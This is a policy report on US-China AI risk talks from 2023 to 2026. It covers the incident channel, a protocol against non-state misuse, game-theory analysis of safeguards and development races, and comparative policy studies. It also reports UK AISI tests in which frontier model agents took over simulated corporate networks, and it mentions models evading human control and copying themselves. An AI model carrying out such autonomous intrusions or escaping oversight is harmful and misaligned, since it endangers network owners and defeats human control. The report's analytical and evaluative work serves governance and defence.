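# Where the United States and China could agree on AI guardrails, and where they are likely to stay divided

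## How AI risk became a subject of US-China talks

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2023 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about dangers that AI could pose to both countries. Officials held the first meeting devoted to the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it themselves, and that September they agreed to open an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel, through which each government would tell the other about serious AI incidents. The measures they have announced do not limit the models that companies in either country may build.

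Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the talks a concrete aim on 14 May 2026, while the two delegations were meeting in Beijing. AsiaOne reported that, in a pre-recorded interview with CNBC, he spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors (people or groups not acting for any state) from exploiting the most powerful AI models. The immediate worry was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had exposed major security flaws in widely used software, and banks were making urgent repairs. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt the financial system. Bessent's department was helping the 11 largest US banks patch their networks, which partly explains why a finance minister was speaking for his government on AI.

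He told CNBC that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance", and he thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. He doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He said Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". It is unclear from these remarks whether he meant a protocol that the two governments would write together or an American one that China would be invited to follow.

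### Models, weights and safeguards

The "most powerful models" in Bessent's statement are what specialists call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year, and by then many more suppliers will offer the same abilities.

A developer trains such a model by running a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data well. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Some companies therefore keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, many of them Chinese, publish the weights for anyone to download.

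An output safeguard is a technical measure that makes a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The developer can train the model to decline requests, such as one for a working attack on a bank's payment system, or run a second program that screens requests and answers. Both methods depend on the developer keeping control of the model, because a thief who copies the weights can leave out the screening program and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

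In this report, a guardrail is a rule that governments agree on, or adopt in parallel, to prevent a specific harm from AI. It might require companies to maintain output safeguards, protect their model weights from theft, or report certain accidents. Bessent's protocol would have been a guardrail in this sense. News reports often also use the word for technical measures such as output safeguards, and sometimes for any restriction on AI companies.

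### From Bletchley to Busan

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit that Britain convened at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or because developers failed to keep them in line with human intent. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. The declaration was a political statement that required no specific action and created no bilateral mechanism between Washington and Beijing.

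Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts had little in common. The Americans said they had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

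When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published that commitment in its own account of the meeting. There was no treaty or any means of checking compliance, but this was the first substantive point about AI on which the two leaders had stated the same position.

Trump's first meeting with Xi after returning to office, in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, was about trade. The White House fact sheet on the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. The Chinese readout mentioned AI only in a list of fields where cooperation looked promising. But the meeting did provide a schedule that the AI talks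 of 2026 have followed. China was to host the 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the United States that year's G20, and a Chinese account of the meeting, AAP's *China, United States can achieve mutual success, shared prosperity*, mentions the two sides supporting each other in both.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a preview from Fudan University in Shanghai, treated AI as a major focus and discussed whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

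On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was answering a question at a daily briefing, and he gave no date or list of topics and did not mention Bessent's protocol. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) led with "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

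Reuters reported on 21 July that an official dialogue was in preparation, and by then Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda in Washington. It also reported that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Bessent had given the reverse explanation, so each side had an account in which the other came to the talks out of weakness. Neither account is strong evidence of the real motives, but both make talking to a rival easier to defend at home. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about Trump in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, telling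 the news agency AFP that the president's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials shortly before the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

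After Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes a passage on AI, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI are similar enough to suggest that officials settled most of the wording together.

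| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
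| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such point |

The difference in names began with Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake". He wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "AI".

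The White House uses "superintelligence" simply as another word for AI, while researchers normally reserve it for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under the researchers' definition, an "SI incident" could exclude most of the accidents that worry the two governments today. The mismatch does little harm for now, but it would cause problems in a binding agreement, because the drafters would have to specify which systems it covers.

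The larger gaps appear in both texts. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz found it equally unclear what they would have to tell each other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, gave AFP three possible incidents: a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would answer the line on each side, and neither text names an office to do so. The phrase "next exchange" is also puzzling because it implies an earlier one, which neither side identified. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first.

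Neither passage on AI mentions non-state actors, the focus of the protocol that the two sides planned in May. In September, Bessent said that future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such actors, as well as autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, Yeni Şafak reported. Within four months, the protocol had gone from something the two sides were going to set up to a possible topic for a later meeting.

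The AI item in the Chinese list gives only a topic and a month, which makes it less specific than the trade and military items. The trade item includes a reciprocal tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods and an institution to carry it out. The two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

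The leaders also differed on what the dialogue should lead to. Before the summit, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China's position was the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* also quotes Xi himself, who said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Their officials were further apart. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. On 28 September, Guo called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for the worldwide governance of AI and wanted the United Nations at the centre of that governance. A bilateral arrangement with no international body above it is about the only form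 compatible with both positions.

### Shenzhen and the road to Miami

On 10 November Bessent spoke about the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech from his prepared remarks. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

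The tone had changed since May. Instead of Washington rolling out American practices to the world, the two sides would now exchange practices, and the emphasis had moved from keeping models away from criminals to testing the models. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent described the dialogue as already established but the channel as still being set up by the governments.

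Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described great personal warmth and continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. In their opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, energy, farmers and his friendship with Xi, while Xi talked about managing differences. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to show results first on something easier, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls were more contentious. Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three presidents signed a joint declaration on strategic stability, international security and energy, according to a Romanian news report, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

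It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held the session that both governments had promised for November, partly because they never said what an "exchange" would be. The Korea Times took the phrase to refer to the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, an hour between the presidents might count, though a working session of officials would be more useful. The trade side of the September agreement is easier to follow. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, the body set up to manage tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

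The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. In September both presidents said they intended to attend each other's summits. According to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026), Trump has since told Fox News that Xi will come and that the two will meet there. He told other reporters only that China would be represented in some form.

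The G20 is unlikely to produce an AI agreement. New technologies are among the summit's themes, along with deregulation and energy security, but Stan reported that the American hosts have asked the group not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had removed much of the substance from the agenda and saw the gathering largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Any result on AI in Miami will probably come from that meeting, where AI will compete for time with a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

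## What makes a risk suitable for agreement between rivals

In an hour together, two presidents can settle one or two points on AI at most, so it matters which risks they choose. Some dangers give the United States and China a reason to act together even while they compete. Others are just as serious, but an agreement on them would reward whichever country broke it. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

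1. Does the harm fall on both countries?
2. Can one country gain by holding out while the other complies?
3. Can each country see whether the other is complying?
4. Would cooperating give the rival useful capability or secrets?

The case for cooperation between rivals is stronger when a risk threatens both and neither can protect itself alone. Criminals who use AI to attack banks can hurt both the United States and China, and so can terrorists who use it to design a pathogen. Unreliable AI products also annoy customers in both countries, but each government can deal with them at home. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites money laundering through cryptocurrency, a crime that crosses borders and that Washington and Beijing have agreed to fight jointly.

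A recent promise shows why visible compliance matters. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even with a written text, a foreign observer could not easily tell whether an officer or a program had chosen a target.

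In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons, Bucknall and colleagues write.

### Safeguards and the weakest link

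When one company's model refuses a dangerous request, the user can try another company's. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this search for the least restrictive system in either country "safety arbitrage". He proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines, so that a malicious user gains nothing by switching. His essay opens a collection by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue, which brings together scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments.

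Safety arbitrage creates a weakest-link problem, in which both countries' protection depends on whichever has the weaker safeguards. Consider a simple game with invented numbers, in which output safeguards cost each country 2 in testing and lost business. Each country gains a benefit of 5, but only if both adopt the safeguards, because attackers will otherwise use the unprotected model. Each cell of the table lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

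| | China adopts safeguards | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| US adopts safeguards | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| US does not | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. If both adopt safeguards, each gets 3, and a country that drops them alone would fall to 0. If neither adopts them, each gets 0, and a country that adopts them alone would fall to −2. Both countries prefer the outcome with safeguards, but they can remain stuck without them because each doubts that its rival will adopt them.

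Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China adopting safeguards. Adopting them is then worth 5*p* − 2 to the United States on average, while doing nothing is worth 0, so adopting is better if *p* is above 2/5, or 40%. This threshold is what the United States gives up by adopting divided by what it gains if China adopts too, so cooperation is easier when safeguards require giving up less. If the United States gave up 1 instead of 2, any probability above 20% would be enough.

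These conditions are fairly encouraging for diplomacy. Neither government has to punish the other, since a country that expects its rival to comply already wants to comply. One of them can also go first. If the United States openly adopts safeguards, China gets 3 by following and 0 by refusing.

The calculation changes if attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, perhaps from a company in another country or as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. If the probability of such a third source is *q*, adopting the safeguards is worth 5*p*(1 − *q*) − 2, because they now bring their benefit only if both countries adopt them and no third source exists. Even if each side is certain that the other will comply, so that *p* is 1, adopting is worthwhile only if *q* is below 60%. With an 80% chance of compliance, *q* must be below 50%.

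Above 60%, the good outcome disappears, and even two governments that trust each other completely would have no reason to pay for safeguards. An agreement between Washington and Beijing therefore depends partly on developers who take no part in the negotiations. The game exaggerates this dependence, because a safeguard in one country still stops users who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. Companies also have reputations to protect, and developers in both countries have signed voluntary safety commitments without waiting for a treaty.

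### Restraint in development

A rule limiting how far or how fast each country could develop frontier models would create different incentives. If one country stopped while the other continued, the one that continued could win customers and perhaps a military advantage. We can illustrate this by raising the payoff for continuing alone from 0 to 5 and keeping the other numbers from the earlier example.

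| | China restrains development | China holds out |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains development | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| US holds out | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If China complies, the United States gets 5 by holding out and 3 by complying. If China holds out, the United States gets 0 by holding out and −2 by complying. Holding out is better by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore hold out and get 0, although each would get 3 if both complied.

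More trust does not help here, because a country still gains by breaking the rule even if it is certain its rival will keep it. An agreement would need some way to catch and penalise a country that did not comply, which the safeguards game did not require. This is one reason to expect rules on misuse before rules on the pace of development. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Qi Haotian, who replied to Chan in the Track II collection, wanted cooperation to proceed in small steps on specific dangerous uses. He also said it must be compatible with economic development, which would rule out most limits on AI progress.

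Some researchers reject the premise that a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Like the game over safeguards, it has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries cooperate and one in which neither does. The argument depends on how leaders rank the dangers. In the paper's main example, American leaders consider losing control of the technology and a decisive Chinese military advantage equally bad. Leaders who feared Chinese dominance much more than loss of control could still prefer to race.

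Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find where one game turns into the other. In their model, two countries choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and they put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%. The best choice depends on the size of the leader's head start, how much the winner takes, how certain the countries are that superintelligence is possible, and how badly they think losing control would hurt them. The model produces four situations:

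- Both countries pause, because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than an accident.
- Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up.

The 15% figure can also be used in the restraint game. Suppose the risk is the same whether one country or both continue development, and a catastrophe would hurt them equally. A country that continues alone can then expect a payoff of 5 minus 15% of the loss from a catastrophe. Once that loss exceeds about 13, the expected payoff falls below the 3 available from mutual restraint, and mutual restraint becomes a stable outcome. Mutual racing also remains stable, because a country whose rival is racing faces the same risk whether or not it stops, and stopping alone would lower its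 payoff by 2.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause could be in each country's own interest, but accept that the room for one currently looks limited. In their model, conditions favour a race when the two countries are almost level. They believe leaders increasingly fear losing control, citing evidence that includes open letters from researchers and polls, one of which found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are weak evidence of how Xi or his advisers weigh the danger. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

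### What the games leave out

Both games end after one choice, but the United States and China will deal with each other for decades. Suppose they play the restraint game repeatedly, and each stops complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that complies gets 3 every round. Complying is then better if there is at least a 40% chance of another round after each one.

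This works only if each country can see what the other is doing. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the required chance of another round rises to about 63%. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, also replying to Chan, expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons because computers and biological laboratories do not have large, distinctive sites. Repetition also helps little if one country believes a single breakthrough would give it a permanent lead, because it would not expect another round on equal terms.

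The games treat each country as one decision-maker, but companies pay for safeguards that also benefit others, and governments change. Biden set safety requirements for AI developers in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). A Chinese official estimating whether Washington will keep a promise has to consider the next election as well as the current president's intentions.

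The players also do not know each other's payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American officials may be preparing for the restraint game against a rival with other priorities, and their preparations could persuade Beijing to start racing. However, the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of government policy, but American officials who want to justify a race can cite it.

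### What the two countries' documents have in common

Both games also assume that the two governments recognise the harm. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for evidence of this in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. They included government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience.

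Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, using categories adapted from a database at Georgetown University. They collected 430 quotations, 241 from the Chinese documents and 189 from the American ones. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements through discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some common understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

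| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems that people cannot interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
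| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong grades are of limited use to negotiators. Both countries want AI products to work reliably and users to understand what they are using, but each can demand that from its own companies. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested taking such topics to technical standards bodies, where common rules would help companies that sell abroad.

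The topic closest to Bessent's original protocol is "dangerous capabilities", which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and models that act or copy themselves without human control. It received only a moderate grade because the agreement was uneven. Overlap on weapons was quite strong, although American documents mentioned them more often. Documents from both countries recognised that AI could help with cyberattacks, for example by writing malicious software. But one American concern was that investment would improve the cyber capabilities of rival states, and a joint rule with China, one of those rivals, can hardly address that. The researchers found little Chinese discussion of persuasion as a dangerous capability, and much less discussion of models evading human control than in the United States.

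Officials also described the danger differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested whether models would produce information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order focused instead on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools already available. A model might therefore fail the Chinese test by repeating a textbook fact about a poison, which gives almost no uplift, or pass it by avoiding forbidden words while helping a user fix a failed experiment.

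China's position was also still changing during the research. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

Despite the moderate grade, Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to stop those capabilities from spreading to non-state actors. Sources in both countries had stressed the need to protect model weights from theft, and hackers who work for neither government threaten both.

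The study has several weaknesses. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American evidence. They used discussion and spot checks to keep the labels consistent, but did not formally measure how often coders agreed. About 85% of the American quotations come from the executive branch, while almost half of the Chinese ones come from companies, so some of the differences may be between government and business rather than between the two countries.

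### Changes since 2024

Chinese thinking on dangerous capabilities has since moved closer to the American documents in that study. In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guide to nearly thirty risks and measures against them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analysed the framework for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The framework's drafters warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended removing sensitive material on these subjects from training data. They also discussed criminals retraining open-weight models and proposed "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control.

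These additions fill some of the gaps that led to the moderate grade. The state newspaper China Daily cited Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as saying the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Testing shows signs of the same change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's own risk evaluations show "closer convergence" with American ones.

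Sheehan and Singer think China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework was written mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The regulator behind it, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of saving it for the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Guidance that shapes rules at home is better evidence of concern than a diplomatic statement would be. The regulator also wants the framework to support governance across borders, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and an expert quoted in China Daily said the new version brought China further into line with international norms.

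The framework is not binding, however, and China has so far used its binding AI rules mainly to control political content. Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue. They also judge that China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that its system for evaluating frontier models lags behind the American one.

American policy has also changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts China's binding regulations for particular uses of AI with the US reliance on voluntary guidance, and reports that the US had no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026. The main guidance is a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that, more recently, China has added rules on human-like AI services and AI agents, while the United States has issued instructions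 for its own agencies and begun work on standards for AI agents.

A new comparison would therefore probably show more Chinese concern about weapons and loss of control, but fewer American federal requirements to compare it with. Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories, found that the two countries' policy statements also differ on the UN's role and on which values the rules should reflect. A narrow agreement on a specific danger could avoid both disputes.

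### What cooperation gives away

Even if a risk threatens both countries, officials may refuse to work on it together for fear of helping their rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They use these criteria to assess four kinds of technical work: protocols (written procedures and good practices), verification (ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre), evaluations (tests of what models can do), and infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research).

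| Type of work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

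Some researchers conclude that protocols and verification are easier for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols are easiest because they mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals can also agree in advance on what verification will reveal, as they did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn how its owner protects it.

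Evaluations are more sensitive because a good test has to bring out a model's full abilities, and a technique that does this for a tester can also help a developer. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may also require expert knowledge that neither country wants to share. The table gives the researchers' judgement rather than experimental results, and it compares only the risks, not the benefits. The benefits may be smaller for protocols because everyone already knows what goes into them.

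In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can expect to learn about American ones too, and each government will have to judge whether it learns more than it gives away.

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes Bessent's plan to share ways of testing advanced models, which could fall under either protocols or evaluations. Officials could agree on which dangers companies should test for, and what result should stop a release, without showing each other the tests. Running a test for biological weapons on each other's models would reveal much more. The safeguards game requires only the first, more limited kind of cooperation, because each country can protect its own models in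 its own way as long as the other has good reason to believe the protection works.

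## Which actors both governments might agree to exclude

An agreement on safeguards has to specify whom they should stop. The United States and China could exclude any person, group or even government that both agreed should get no dangerous help from a frontier model. The exclusion would cover only particular kinds of help, such as help with work on a pathogen or an attack on a bank's network, because no company can stop a terrorist from using a chatbot to translate a letter. It would not cover autonomous agents that break into outside systems without anyone's orders.

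Neither government has published a definition of the actors it would exclude. Fudan University's preview of the Beijing summit cited a Wall Street Journal report that the agenda had narrowed to three risks, including large-scale attacks by non-state actors using open-source frontier models.

### Terrorists and criminals

Terrorist and criminal groups are the easiest actors to exclude. Both countries are targets of these groups, and neither government needs them to have frontier models. Neither country falls behind the other when a chatbot refuses to help a ransomware gang, which locks its victims' files and demands payment. Hass and Chan write in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that such cooperation requires neither broad trust nor compromise on national interests.

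People on both sides of the rivalry accept this argument. Sullivan (2026), Biden's former national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that terrorists with AI could threaten both countries. Zheng Lefeng, a participant in the Track II dialogue, finds that the two governments' views of the threat overlap heavily. He wants them to restrict what third parties can get and to leave each other's AI development alone.

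In the same collection of essays, Chan lists seven ways in which AI could help a malicious group:

| Threat | What AI could add |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Many agents that look for weaknesses at the same time and write code to exploit them |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Convincing false recordings and news reports, and chatbots that spread rumours |
| Phishing | Large numbers of personalised messages that imitate colleagues or friends |
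| Biological and chemical weapons | Expert-level guidance for people without training |
| Data collection and targeting | Profiles of people, companies or agencies, drawn from public information |
| Attack planning | Rehearsals against simulated defences |
| Autonomous weapons | Cheap drones that find and strike targets on their own |

The two governments could hardly write a joint rule covering everything in the table. American free-speech law protects much false political speech that Chinese regulators would remove. Data collection and planning depend on ordinary skills that businesses pay for every day, so a model that refused all such requests would be nearly useless. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are better candidates for a joint rule, and Chan proposes common safeguards in these areas.

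Qi Haotian thinks a threat depends on its setting as much as on the technology, and he describes five dimensions of risk. The first is uplift, or how much AI adds to what a group could already do. The second is the speed and scale that automation allows. The third is attribution, since investigators often struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack or started a rumour. The fourth is the combination of AI with other sensitive fields, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons. The fifth is gaps in ordinary governance, for example when police and courts in different countries do not work together or when online platforms are not accountable to anyone.

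Qi thinks systemic danger comes from several of these at once. AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. A deepfake does limited harm by itself and much more as part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile society. If he is right, governments can reduce some of the danger without changing the models, by supervising laboratories or speeding up requests between police forces.

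### How capable the models are at hacking

Fear of cyberattacks did more than fear of any other danger to get AI onto the leaders' agenda. Senior Trump administration officials had openly mocked AI safety, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes their change of mind to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April 2026 and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

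China did not get early access to the Mythos model. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* described concern that bad actors could use it to get into Chinese software and financial systems. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reported that Chinese officials also worried that someone would use it against their economy. American officials talked mainly about criminals and terrorists, while Beijing presumably counted the United States among the possible attackers.

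The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The AI agent starts with no passwords and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) available.

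An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5 and much better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

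| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | Completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models on this test. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as six successes against three would still occur more than a third of the time.

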